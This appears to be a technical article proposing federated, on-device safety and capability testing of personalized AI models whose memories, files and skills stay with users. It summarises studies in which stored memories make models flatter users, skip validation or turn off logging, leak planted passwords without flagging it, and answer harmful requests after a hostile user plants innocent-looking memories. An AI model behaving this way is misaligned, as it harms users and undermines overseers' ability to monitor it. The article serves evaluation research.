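# Testing personalized AI models where their memory lives: federated and on-device evaluation with aggregate reports

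## Why a test of the base model does not cover the models people use

A personalized AI model is a language model that stores information about one user or company and uses it in later answers. Most safety testing is done on the model as its developer releases it, before it has stored any such information. Federated evaluation can close part of that gap by running the test where the private information is stored. Only a score is sent back, and a server combines it with the scores of many other users. The method borrows from federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays with its owners.

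Marta, an invented user, is a translator who has talked to the same assistant almost daily for a year. It has saved notes on her clients, her insomnia, her brother's death, her hiking trips and her worries about rent, and it can search her mail. Before release, the developer gave the model a long list of harmful requests and counted how often it refused. That test included none of Marta's conversations, notes or mail. Two studies from 2026 found that memories often change a model's answers, so the count may not hold for her assistant.

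### What an instance adds to the base model

The base model is the model as its developer released it, before it adapts to anyone. Adapted state is everything it has gained since, and an instance is one base model together with one user's or one company's adapted state. Marta's assistant is an instance. Her neighbour, with the same app and the same model underneath, has a different one. Adapted state comes in five kinds:

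- Text memories are notes about the user that software places in the model's context window, the text a model reads before it answers. Claude saves them as separate topics while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT works differently: OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads across many past conversations and keeps revising what the assistant remembers of the user.
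- Retrieved files are documents and conversations that the software looks up when a request seems to need them. The sources in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* include past chats, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail.
- Settings include custom instructions, which the user writes to tell the assistant what it should know and how it should respond.
- Saved skills are procedures that an agent (a model that can use tools and act on its own) keeps for reuse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, describe how OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own machine, loads files of persistent state into the context and can update them as it learns from use. Saved skills need the same machinery.
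- Fine-tuned weights come from further training on a customer's own data. Microsoft offers this under the name Copilot Tuning, in a preview that Microsoft restricts to organisations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences.

Only fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The other four kinds of personalization change its input, so a developer can truthfully report that Marta is using exactly the model it tested.

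Adapted state is also stored in three different places, and who could test it depends on the place. OpenClaw keeps its state on the user's device. ChatGPT's and Claude's memories are stored in the provider's cloud; Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, uses memory when it runs there but not when it runs on the user's computer. The third place is a company's tenant, its separate area inside a cloud service. Microsoft stores Copilot's memories in a hidden folder of each user's Exchange mailbox, and tuned agents operate entirely inside the customer's tenant. Some systems fall between device and cloud. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes servers that process personal data inside enclaves, hardware-isolated areas that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read, and discard the data when the session ends.

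### Evidence that ordinary memories change safety results

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) introduces PS-Bench, a benchmark that puts the same harmful requests to an assistant with and without memories of an ordinary user. The memories come from ten personas in an existing set of long dialogues about routines, hobbies, work and plans. The requests come from five established safety benchmarks and cover eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and abuse. An automatic judge marks an answer as harmful if it accepts the premise, follows the instruction and gives details someone could act on. The share of harmful answers is called the attack success rate, but nobody attacks the memory in this set-up. It contains only harmless information that the assistant collected in normal conversation.

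The team ran five memory frameworks (the software around a model that writes, stores and fetches memories) on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each framework fetched three memories per request. The average attack success rate was higher in all 25 combinations than for the same model without memory. The smallest relative rise was 15.8%, from 23.1% to 26.8%, for GPT-4o-mini with the framework Mem0. The largest was 243.7%, from 9.0% to 30.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent. Adding memory can also change which model looks safer. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a much lower attack success rate than GPT-4o-mini without memory, but a higher one with LDAgent, at 30.9% against 28.1%.

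Guo and colleagues describe a mechanism they call intent legitimation, in which a true fact about the user makes a harmful request look reasonable. In their example, a persona named Audrey likes hiking, and the assistant treats a harmful request about fire as a question about campfires. They tested this by adding fifty harmless synthetic dialogues on themes such as depression, illness and money trouble. The attack success rate against GPT-4o rose mainly when the theme matched the category of the request, and otherwise stayed level or fell. The kind of memory therefore seems to matter more than the amount.

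It also matters whose memories they are. For a harder set of 1,986 requests, a model reworded harmful requests to suit each persona's life. The memory-free assistant did about as well on these as on the originals, while the assistant with memories did much worse. Deborah, a persona who has lost people close to her and leans on the assistant emotionally, showed the largest increase. Evan, whose chats are mostly about daily routine, showed the smallest. Marta is closer to Deborah, which an average over ten personas would not show.

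The study has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Part of the dialogue is synthetic, each harmful request stands alone instead of arising within a conversation, and the assistants handle only text and use no tools. Ten personas cannot show how common people like Deborah are among real users. In a longitudinal study published in May 2026, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues examine whether the risk grows as memories accumulate.

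Zhang and colleagues filled some of these gaps in June 2026. They tested three memory frameworks and OpenClaw, which does use tools, on six models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sycophancy here means agreeing with the user's stored beliefs when the task calls for an objective answer. Tool-call drift means that a remembered trait, such as impatience, changes a safety-relevant setting in an unrelated task. For example, the agent might skip a validation step or turn off logging. In the jailbreak test, a hostile user plants innocent-looking memories through normal conversation, then makes a harmful request that fits them.

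| Failure rate, average over six models (%) | No memory | A-Mem | Mem0 | MemOS | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 19 | 42 | 40 | 45 | 44 |
| Tool-call drift | 39 | 70 | 75 | 76 | 61 |
| Jailbreak with planted memories | 3 | 23 | 19 | 21 | 20 |

These averages are computed from the study's detailed results because its running text sometimes differs from them. For example, the introduction gives a memory-free rate of 5.1% for tool-call drift, but the detailed results average 39%.

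The results for individual models are more instructive than the averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest tool-call drift of the six models without memory (22.9%) but the second highest with memory under every framework (77.1% to 91.4%). GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no harmful answers in the memory-free jailbreak test, but with planted memories GPT-5.1 gave them in 11% to 14% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 17.5% to 22%. The base model still matters a lot, since GPT-5.1 let memories leak into unrelated tasks in at most 2.5% of cases, while the small Qwen-3-8B did so in over 70%.

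Zhang and colleagues also propose a filter for memory retrieval, which gives them a reason to show a large problem. Their jailbreak test follows the PS-Bench set-up, so the two studies are not fully independent. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged most of the failures, but the gaps in the table are too wide for a modest bias in the judge to explain.

### What an instance can do and what it will do

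Both studies measure behaviour, meaning what an instance does when someone asks. A capability test measures something else: what an instance can do when it tries, on a set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is easy to read a higher attack success rate as a more capable model, and in PS-Bench that reading is almost certainly wrong. The researchers cut the rate by about 27% on average with a short reminder that told GPT-4o-mini not to use personal information to excuse unsafe requests. A reminder cannot take away knowledge, so the model must have had the harmful answer all along and become readier to give it. (With one framework, MemOS, the reminder took the rate to 19.6%, below the 23.1% of the model with no memory. Part of its effect is therefore plain extra caution.)

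Memory can also change a model's capability, and the published evidence for that is benign. OpenAI compares ChatGPT's answers to a question about underwater flash photography with and without memory. Without memory, ChatGPT returns a generic shopping checklist, while with memory it names a trigger that fits the user's camera and housing. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures for factual recall, which rose from 67.9% with the 2025 memory system to 82.8% with the 2026 one. These figures measure usefulness on tests that OpenAI designed.

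The safety concern is an extrapolation from that evidence. A chemist's instance with a year of laboratory notes, or an agent with a saved skill that records what worked after ten failed attempts, might finish a dangerous task that the base model fails. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a dangerous-capability test across real users' instances, so the size of the effect is unknown. The evidence on refusals and tool settings cannot substitute for such a test.

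The distinction also changes how a test has to work. A refusal is a good result in a behaviour test, but in a capability test it hides the ability being measured, so the tester has to get the instance to try.

### Why not copy the memories out

A developer could collect a sample of real memories, load them alongside the base model in its laboratory and run the tests there. The tester could then read every answer, repeat runs and investigate odd results. For ChatGPT and Claude, the memories are already stored on the provider's servers, so they would not have to be sent over the internet.

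Privacy is the first obstacle to testing with users' real memories. A year of memories can include health, money, grief and the affairs of other people who never agreed to share them. Anthropic does not store sensitive topics such as health or religion by default, but users can turn this on. Data-protection law is the second obstacle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to collect personal data for a stated purpose and to collect only what that purpose needs, and it sets a higher bar for health data. A user who let an assistant remember an illness so that it could suggest recipes has not clearly agreed to the use of that information in safety testing.

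Contracts with companies are stricter still. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on content from business workspaces. That promise does not cover testing, but a customer who negotiated for it is unlikely to welcome a copy of its staff's memories in a test laboratory. Even within a company, the owner of a Claude workspace cannot view or edit members' individual memories. With Copilot Tuning, the fine-tuned model is itself sensitive, and copying it out of the tenant would defeat the reason for keeping it there.

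Collecting many people's memories in one place also creates a security risk, because the central store would be worth far more to a thief than any one phone. Google designed Private AI Compute so that its own administrators cannot reach user data even in an emergency. A test that needed copies of that data would require Google to undo this protection.

A copy of a model's adapted state may be outdated or incomplete. Claude updates its memories as the user chats, so a copy goes out of date within days. The summary that ChatGPT shows its user, which a volunteer might hand over, can leave out details that the system still uses.

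Developers can more easily test with invented personas, as PS-Bench did. They should probably do so anyway, because it requires no user data and reveals the mechanism. But this method can't measure how many real instances resemble Deborah, or find combinations of memories, files and skills that nobody thought to invent.

### Bringing the test to the data

Federated learning dealt with a similar problem in training. A server sends the current model to a selection of devices. Each device trains it on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to devices with more data, updates the shared model and begins another round. The raw data stays on the devices, but the changes can reveal something about it, so these systems often add further protection.

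Federated evaluation keeps the arrangement and drops the training. The server sends out a test: the items, the scoring rule and instructions for running it. Each instance answers with its adapted state in place, software on the device or in the tenant scores the answers, and only the scores go back. If the software also runs the items without the adapted state, it can return the paired difference

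D = score with adapted state − score without it,

which separates the effect of the memories from the strength of the base model. PS-Bench makes the same comparison, with invented users in a laboratory.

The evaluation produces an aggregate report, which gives statistics over many instances, such as a mean, a histogram or a count above a threshold, but no individual results. If 1,000 instances show an average rise of one point in harmful answers, every instance may have risen by one point, or twenty may have risen by fifty while the rest stayed the same. Only the second case calls for an urgent search for what the affected instances have in common. A histogram or a count above a threshold would show the difference, but small counts are also where a report comes closest to exposing individuals. Differential privacy, a guarantee that usually works by adding noise, protects those individuals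 but makes the small counts less accurate.

The report goes to an assessor, who must judge whether the deployed systems are safe enough. The assessor may be the developer's own safety team, an outside evaluator or a regulator. In an ordinary laboratory test, the assessor can open the transcript behind a surprising score. Here the assessor has only the statistics and whatever evidence exists that the right test ran on the right instances.

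Google already does part of this. For Private AI Compute, it uses what it calls confidential federated analytics, in which software in enclaves processes individual records and Google sees only anonymous statistics. A capability test requires much more of each instance than analytics does, because the instance has to work through whole tasks and have its answers graded without anyone outside reading them.

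## Running the test inside the user's own instance

While Marta's laptop charges overnight, a federated test would copy what her assistant has stored about her, run a set of tasks on the copy and send back one or two numbers. Each step below has a precedent in keyboards, speech recognition or laboratory work on agents, but the full sequence is a proposal.

1. Choose the instances. The server publishes a description of the test with a sampling rate, and each device draws at random whether to take part. Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, describe an Apple system that works this way for speech recognition and other features.
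2. Send the test. A chosen device downloads the items, the scoring rule and the settings for the run.
3. Copy the adapted state. Software takes a snapshot of Marta's notes, files, settings and skills and puts it in a separate workspace.
4. Run every item with the snapshot loaded, and again without it. Everything else must match: the model version, the tools, the sampling settings, the limits on time and steps. In PS-Bench, for example, Guo and colleagues gave the memory-free assistant the same prompt template minus the user's details.
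5. Score both answers on the device, often without a reference answer to check against.
6. Take the paired difference, D.
7. Delete the snapshot, the answers and the logs.
8. Report D over an encrypted channel. Apple also lets users look up in their privacy settings what their device has sent.

A device could send both scores instead of D alone. That reveals a little more about the user, but the server can then check whether instances with a low starting score gain more than the rest.

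### Why the test subtracts

Marta's score reflects several things that have nothing to do with her memories, such as the version of the app, the language setting and perhaps a compressed model that fits on her machine. Her neighbour's score reflects a different mix. For one instance and one item, write

score with adapted state = b + m + e

score without it = b + e′

Here b is the expected score from that device on that item with no memories, m is the effect of the memories, and e and e′ are chance variation, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Subtracting gives D = m + (e − e′), so b cancels, however much it varies from user to user. The remaining differences between users come from chance and from how their memories affect the score, and the test is meant to detect the latter.

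Subtraction also removes much of the variation between easy and hard items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the saving for two models A and B on the same n questions:

Var(paired) = Var(unpaired) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B) / n

where x_A and x_B are the scores to expect from each model on a question. The more the two agree on which questions are easy, the larger the saving. In Miller's worked example the two models' scores correlate at 0.5 and luck plays no part. The formula then halves the variance, although the paper prints a reduction of one third. An instance with and without its memories should agree more than two unrelated models do, but this can fail. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compares models' answers to images before and after someone alters them. Pairing shortened the standard error by about 40% for digital corruption, but by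 less than 10% for the most extreme alteration, after which the models' scores hardly varied. Pairing would probably help least with an instance whose memories change nearly every answer.

Random variation in scores does not cancel out, and there is a lot of it on a single device. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, as an example. The smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect is about 11 points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

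A device would run far fewer than 164 items. Suppose it runs 20 pass-or-fail items once with the memories and once without, the memories have no effect, and the two runs still disagree on 30% of items, equally often in each direction. About 75 in every 1,000 instances will then show a rise of 20 points or more. An assessor who receives only the number of instances above that threshold would mistake this random variation for an effect of the memories. With five runs per condition, fewer than one in 1,000 instances would show a rise that large, but each device would have to make 200 attempts instead of 40.

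More devices make the average more precise, which is why Paulik and colleagues treat only results from many devices as meaningful. But adding devices doesn't broaden a narrow test. If every device gets the same 20 items, a million devices will give a very precise estimate of memory's effect on those items but little information about others the developer might have picked. Giving each device its own random sample from a larger bank fixes this, though it makes individual values of D harder to compare.

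D may also include an effect of having more text in the context. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 38 people a chatbot for two weeks, then compared how flattering several models' advice was with and without each person's conversations, which averaged 90 queries. They also tried synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the participants, and these alone made Llama 4 Scout's advice 15% more agreeable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice became 9% more agreeable with synthetic conversations and 45% more agreeable with a memory profile of the actual user. A third run with filler text of the same length would separate the two effects but take 50% more compute. The study is probably the closest anyone has come to the paired comparison with real users' chat histories, but the researchers collected the conversations centrally, with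 consent, and ran nothing on participants' devices.

### Google's keyboard study

The method comes from work on a much smaller model, the one that suggests the next word in Google's phone keyboard. It had 1.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Google researchers wanted to know whether fine-tuning it on each person's own typing would help. That typing stayed on the phones, so they ran the experiment there, as described in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews et al., 2019).

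A phone took part when it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network. It split the user's stored text by time, using the earlier 80% for training and the later 20% for testing. It scored the shared model on the test text, fine-tuned it on the training text, scored it again on the test text and uploaded the change in accuracy. Splitting by time rather than at random matches real use, where a keyboard has to predict future typing from past typing.

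With the best training settings, mean accuracy rose from 0.166 to 0.19, or roughly one more correct prediction in every 42, and 47% of users gained at least 0.02. Another configuration lowered mean accuracy by 0.019, and small training batches with a high learning rate left a large share of users with a worse keyboard.

The averages were a poor guide to what happened to individual users. At a larger batch size, the higher of two learning rates gave a lower mean gain (0.015 versus 0.018), but more users gained at least 0.02 (39% versus 29%). The higher rate spread the results more widely in both directions. In a safety test, relying on the mean could lead evaluators to mistakenly prefer the version of a memory system with the smaller average rise in harmful answers, even though it badly affects more users.

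The paper gives two sample sizes for the table of mean changes, over 500,000 clients in the caption and reports from over 300,000 devices in the text, and doesn't explain the difference. The histograms, which the 47% comes from, cover tens of thousands of users. Any of these samples is large enough to support the conclusions above.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a gate that accepts a personalized model only if it meets set conditions, so a user whose keyboard got worse keeps the shared model. They used the study to work out those conditions and left live use for later. Similar gates now exist for agents. SkillOpt, which *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) mentions, accepts a change to an agent's skills only after testing it on held-out tasks. A safety gate could refuse to load a skill that pushes an instance over a limit. But a gate acts on one device's result, which includes noise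 that averaging across devices would remove. With the 20 items above and a limit of 20 points, the gate would block about 75 harmless instances in 1,000.

A capability test is harder to run than the keyboard test in almost every respect. The keyboard's test items were the user's own sentences, which already contained the right answers. The model was tiny and had no memory to write to, and none of the items could hurt anybody.

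### What happens as memory grows

Google's users gained more from personalization the more text they had typed, until the gain levelled off. For an assistant with a memory, the worry is that risk also grows with use. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in the laboratory, without any attacker, in *Remembering More, Risking More*.

In the first experiment, an email agent with memory handled the mailbox of one employee of Enron, the energy company that failed in 2001. Its unsafe replies accumulated over the 20 months of mail, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the incoming mail became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. A plot of failures over time therefore can't show whether memory caused them.

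So they held the questions fixed and varied only the memory. For each length of exposure they reset the agent, replayed the first part of the message stream to fill its memory, froze the memory and put the same 40 probes to it in read-only mode. They did this every 200 messages, for eight designs of memory, on Enron mail and on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. The main text counts a violation as caused by memory when three conditions hold:

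1. An automatic judge calls the answer with memory unsafe.
2. The matching answer without memory is safe.
3. The unsafe content matches something that the agent retrieved from its memory.

An appendix lists different requirements. The answer must contain a violation, the unsafe detail must be absent from the incoming message, and the judge must quote a supporting passage from memory. The run without memory becomes an optional check, though only the paired run shows that the answer would have been safe without the memory. The quoted passage shows where the content came from. A local test can do both, since the quotation need not leave the device.

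On the synthetic streams, the rate of violations caused by memory rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for designs that search the whole history. For a design that keeps only recent messages, the rate stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on Enron mail were lower, at 0.05 to 0.15, but also rose. The upward trend remained when the researchers shuffled the messages, so the memory's contents seem to matter more than the order in which they arrived. However, one design that stores memories in a tree did much better after a full shuffle.

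These rates do not show how often real users would meet a violation, because the team picked the hard probes from those that at least one design had failed in a pilot run. The judge also flagged too many violations. When a human checked 855 pairs of answers, only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory held up, though the judge had missed none. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise the rate equally at every memory length and so cannot produce a trend. This is doubtful, because in their own check the judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe answers without memory (4.5%) but 112 of 678 safe answers with it (16.5%). If false alarms become more common when there is a memory to misread, they may also become more common as the memory grows.

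The results for agents that use tools are more convincing because they need no judge. The team planted unique strings in place of passwords in the files of OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw. The agent could read these files for its work but should never repeat the strings. A program searched for them in the agent's reply, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls. Each of 20 developer tasks involved a workflow note that the agent had saved earlier. The researchers surrounded the same note with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer conversation.

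Violations rose with the amount of filler in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. That gap is only four tasks out of 20, so the sizes of the increases are rough, though their direction is consistent. No agent pointed out that something was wrong.

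A test on real devices could not copy this design exactly, because Marta's instance has only its present state and nobody can replay her year from the start. The software could remove notes newer than a given date, but this fails where a background process keeps rewriting old memories, as ChatGPT's does. It is simpler to report D separately for small, medium and large memories. But people with large memories differ from other users in many ways, so a higher D among them would not prove that memory growth caused it.

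The violation rate in this study also counts only harm that memory adds, so unlike D, it can't fall below zero. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports a case in which a language model repeatedly condensed an agent's memory. The memory helped the agent at first but later pushed its score below what it got with no memory. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* counts gains and regressions separately because an average hides the losses. A device could likewise report how many items its memories turned from fail to pass and how many from pass to fail.

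### Keeping the test out of the memory

An assistant that saves notes as it works will save notes about the test. If the test ran on Marta's live memory, the assistant might record that she is interested in pathogens and draw on that the next time she asked about a cough. The instance would also have already seen the test items when the next round of testing began.

Even within a single round, repeated trials stop being independent once a later trial can read what an earlier one learned (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *SkillBuffBench*). Their benchmark, which has a published design but no results yet, gives every memory-free run a new workspace and session. Runs share no history, cache or memory folders, and nothing one run produces enters the context of another. A local test can adopt these rules, except that each run with memory starts from a fresh copy of the same snapshot.

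Some tests deliberately let the state carry over. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for long-lived assistants, an agent that wrongly deletes something in one session no longer has it in the next, and the benchmark counts any failure that results. That suits a study of long-term use, but in a capability test it would make the score on item 20 depend on a mistake on item 3.

Copying notes and skills is easy, since most of them are small text files. Connected services are harder to reproduce. Marta's assistant can search her mail, and an agent under test with a live connection might email one of her clients. Read-only access prevents this, but then the agent fails any task that involves sending something, whatever its ability. A simulated mailbox avoids both problems, but somebody has to build it and keep it close enough to the real service.

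If Marta's D is extraordinarily high, nobody can find out why once the copy is deleted. The device could keep the snapshot and the answers for a few days and ask whether she wants to share them, but during that time her laptop would hold a record of the assistant's attempts at dangerous tasks.

### Items that thousands of strangers receive

A test item becomes less useful once people can read it, because somebody may post it online and a later model may train on it, and a high score then shows memorization. In a laboratory, Dong and colleagues can hide the reference solutions and the scoring program from the agent and block all network traffic except to the model and to services that a task declares. If a run tries to reach a blocked source, its result does not count. A federated test can apply the same rules to the agent, but it can't easily hide the items from the machine's owner. Blocking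 the network also cuts off connected apps, which are part of the adapted state.

The developer can limit leaks by giving each device a few items from a large bank. With 1,000 items, 20 per device and 10,000 devices, each item still reaches about 200 devices. If the owners of around 150 devices pooled their items, they would have 95% of the bank. Replacing the bank after every round helps, but writing 1,000 expert-level tasks is expensive, and using new tasks makes scores harder to compare across rounds.

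Some test items are dangerous even if nobody publishes them. A good question about making a pathogen more transmissible may contain a hint that took an expert years to learn, and a successful answer would put a set of instructions on a stranger's laptop. A developer should not send such items to users' devices. It could use them only on instances that already run in its own cloud, and process them inside an enclave so that neither the user nor the staff see the answers. Instances on users' own machines would go untested on those items.

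In place of dangerous tasks, the developer can use stand-ins, which are harmless tasks that need the same skills. Planted fake passwords are a good example, since an agent that leaks a fake password would presumably leak a real one. The link between the harmless task and the dangerous one is much weaker in biology. The developer would have to show in its laboratory that scores on the harmless task track scores on the dangerous one. It could show this for the base model and for invented users, but not for each real user's memories.

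### Long tasks on small machines

The tasks that matter most for dangerous capabilities tend to be long. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 agent tasks in fields such as science, finance and cybersecurity, and its authors estimate that human specialists would need more than an hour for 81 of them and more than four hours for 28. Suppose that one attempt at a much shorter task takes a phone 30 minutes. The 200 attempts from the noise calculation would take 100 hours, or more than twelve eight-hour nights on the charger. Apple's system aborts a task when the user unplugs the phone, so many of those nights would produce no results.

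This applies mainly when the model runs on the device. The OpenClaw agents in the longitudinal study used Claude and GPT models, which normally run on their providers' servers, so the device only has to hold the files and run the tools. Speed is then less of a problem, but someone other than the user should pay for the computing.

If the model does run on a phone, the developer can save time in several ways, each with a drawback. Shorter items may not measure the ability in question. Giving each phone two or three items and pooling the results preserves the mean of D but makes a histogram over users almost meaningless. Because the base model is the same everywhere, the developer can run the memory-free half in its laboratory, which halves the work on the phone, but D then includes any difference between the laboratory and the phone. The developer can also send the snapshot to an enclave in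 the cloud, but then the memories leave the phone.

### Weak attempts

A hurried run on a user's device will often understate what the instance can do. The score depends partly on the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its files. Li and colleagues ran the same models with the same skills in different harnesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60.8% of tasks in Google's own harness and 52.8% in OpenHands, an independent one. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands, while the harness made almost no difference for GPT-5.5. A test that brings its own generic harness could therefore understate an instance's ability by about eight points. Using the user's existing harness avoids this but makes results from different products harder to combine.

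SkillsBench also gives the closest available measurement of how much saved skills can help. Skills written by human experts raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%, and from 29.5% to 48.4% on the seven cybersecurity tasks. When agents wrote their own skills just before the task, all three combinations tested scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. So a good skill library could make an instance much more capable than its base model, while a library the instance wrote itself might make it less capable. Neither condition covers the case that worries people most, an agent that writes down what finally worked after many failures.

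Subtracting the memory-free score does not correct for weak attempts. If the time limit is too short to solve an item with or without the memories, D is zero, even if the memories would have led to a solution given another hour. The developer can detect weak attempts by comparing the memory-free run on the device with its own best laboratory result for the same base model and items. If the laboratory reaches 50% and the phones average 30%, the weak set-up on the phones is lowering the score by 20 points. This comparison is a good reason to keep the memory-free run on the device, even though the laboratory could do it more cheaply. The developer still cannot add D to the laboratory's 50%, because the same memories may be worth more or less to a stronger attempt. In SkillsBench, the gain from the same skills ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points across combinations of model and harness.

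The test on a user's device has to use the ordinary model, which will refuse many of the hazardous items. In the laboratory, a developer can test a version that does not refuse, but sending that version to thousands of laptops would create the danger that the test is meant to detect. PS-Bench found that memories make models more likely to answer harmful requests, so a positive D on hazardous items may mean only that the instance refused less often. The device should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers and base its capability score on items that the ordinary model will attempt. This score does not show what the instance could do on the items it refused.

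## Grading answers that nobody outside can read

In a laboratory, people catch automatic graders' mistakes by reading transcripts. For *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a study of safety methods that work on a model's internal activations, one of the researchers read all 624 answers without seeing the automatic labels, and that reading became the reference set. A human check also revealed the judge's false alarms in the May 2026 memory study. Nobody can check Marta's answers this way, so any grading mistake goes into D.

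### Which items need a judge

The risk depends on how the device scores an item:

- Some items have a fixed answer key, such as multiple-choice questions and sums. Software compares the instance's answer with the key.
- A program can check others. It runs the code that the agent wrote, looks for the file that the agent had to create, or searches the logs for a planted password.
- The rest need a judge, because no short rule can decide whether an answer gives usable help with a crime or flatters the user.

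Answer keys and checking programs are the same on every device, so the developer can find most of their faults in its laboratory by reading the base model's answers. Personalization can still cause new faults. If Marta's assistant has saved a note that she likes numbers written as words, a checker that looks for "42" will mark "forty-two" wrong. D would then show a loss of ability when only the format had changed.

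Capability tests should use answer keys and checking programs wherever they can, but tests of harmful behaviour mostly can't, so the device has to estimate the grade.

### Apple's estimate of speech recognition errors

Apple's federated system evaluates some features for which users supply the right answer themselves. For app suggestions, the phone stores the situation and the app that the user then opened. For dictation, it has a recording and the recognizer's guess, but no correct transcript. Paulik and colleagues considered using the corrections that people type, but these cover only the errors that people notice and bother to fix. Ratings of transcripts depend on users being willing to give them, and different users rate differently.

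The usual measure is the word error rate, the smallest number of word edits that turns the recognizer's transcript into the correct one, divided by the number of words in the correct one. Apple replaced it with an estimate that needs no correct transcript:

eWER(U) = 100 × (1 − (1/|U|) Σ c(W, x)) + ρ

U is the recognizer's transcript of one utterance, |U| is its length in words, and the sum runs over its words W. A separate confidence model gives each word a score c between 0 and 1 for how likely the recognizer is to have got it right, using features x such as sound likelihoods and durations. If five words score 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.98 and 0.97, the mean is 0.88 and the estimate is 12% plus ρ. The constant ρ makes up for words the recognizer left out, which have no score.

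Apple chose features for its confidence model that depend as little as possible on the personalized vocabulary. Suppose a phone has learned the name Siobhan from its owner's contacts. The recognizer will now favour that name, and if the confidence model's features reflected this preference, personalization could raise the confidence score whether or not the name was right.

The team tested the estimate with a simple form of personalization that used only contact names:

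| Test set | Requests | Actual error (%) | Estimated error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, with human transcripts | 3,654 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Federated | 10,000 | unknown | 14.4 |
| Federated | 100,000 | unknown | 13.2 |
| Federated | 300,000 | unknown | 13.1 |

On the central set, the estimate was almost exactly right. The federated estimate needed at least 100,000 requests to settle at around 13%, which Paulik and colleagues attributed mainly to noise in the confidence scores. They traced the remaining one-point gap to recordings that contained only background noise, which had been removed from the central set but were still on real phones.

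So the estimator was probably working, and the central test set was a poor sample of what users record. An assessor who saw only the 12.1% and 13.1% figures could not have told a poor test set from an estimator that fails on real devices. Apple could, because it knew how the set had been made.

Apple could also check its results later, because the server combined the phone's transcript with its own and so had the final text. Human graders transcribed a random sample of several thousand anonymized requests. On 1,504 of these that contained words from the user's own vocabulary, personalization cut the actual error rate from 24.4% to 20.1%. A test of Marta's memories would have no such sample for people to grade.

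### Device scores and what users experienced

A correct grade on the device may still be a poor predictor of results in use. In the same 2021 work, Apple tuned a news recommender on phones, using whether the user opened an article as the label. The first round of tuning cut the prediction loss by 86% and the second by 23%. In live comparisons against the old settings, daily article views rose by 1.98% after the first round and by 1.87% after the second. Only the second round also increased the time people spent in the app. The rounds defined a successful recommendation differently, so the two losses should not be compared, but readers could easily have compared them if an aggregate report gave only the losses.

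The gap was more awkward in a newer case, which Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, describe. Apple's assistant has to pick an app when a user asks for music without naming one. The team trained the model that picks the app on users' devices, then compared it with the old one on two measures:

- The share of requests where the model opened the app that the user wanted rose from 89.18% to 89.86%.
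- The share where the model would have asked the user to choose stayed at 1.99%.

Apple then ran a two-week live experiment on about 15 million devices. The task completion rate rose by 0.07%, and the assistant asked users to choose 15.6% less often. The device scores had shown no change in how often it asked. Ji and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible cause is that the stored examples come from occasions when users gave explicit feedback, which may not be typical.

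The labels here were users' own choices, which made grading about as easy as it can be, yet the scores still missed one of the two live effects. Apple could run the live experiment because the worst outcome was the wrong music app, but nobody can safely check a score for dangerous capability by waiting to see what users do with that capability.

### How accurate small judges are

The usual grader for open-ended answers is another language model with written criteria. It could run on Marta's laptop or in an enclave. An enclave has room for a larger model, but the answers have to leave the laptop. Google already runs a language model over private transcripts in enclaves to produce usage statistics. On the laptop, memory limits the grader's size. At four bits per parameter, a grader with 14 billion parameters needs about 7 GB, and one with 4 billion needs about 2 GB.

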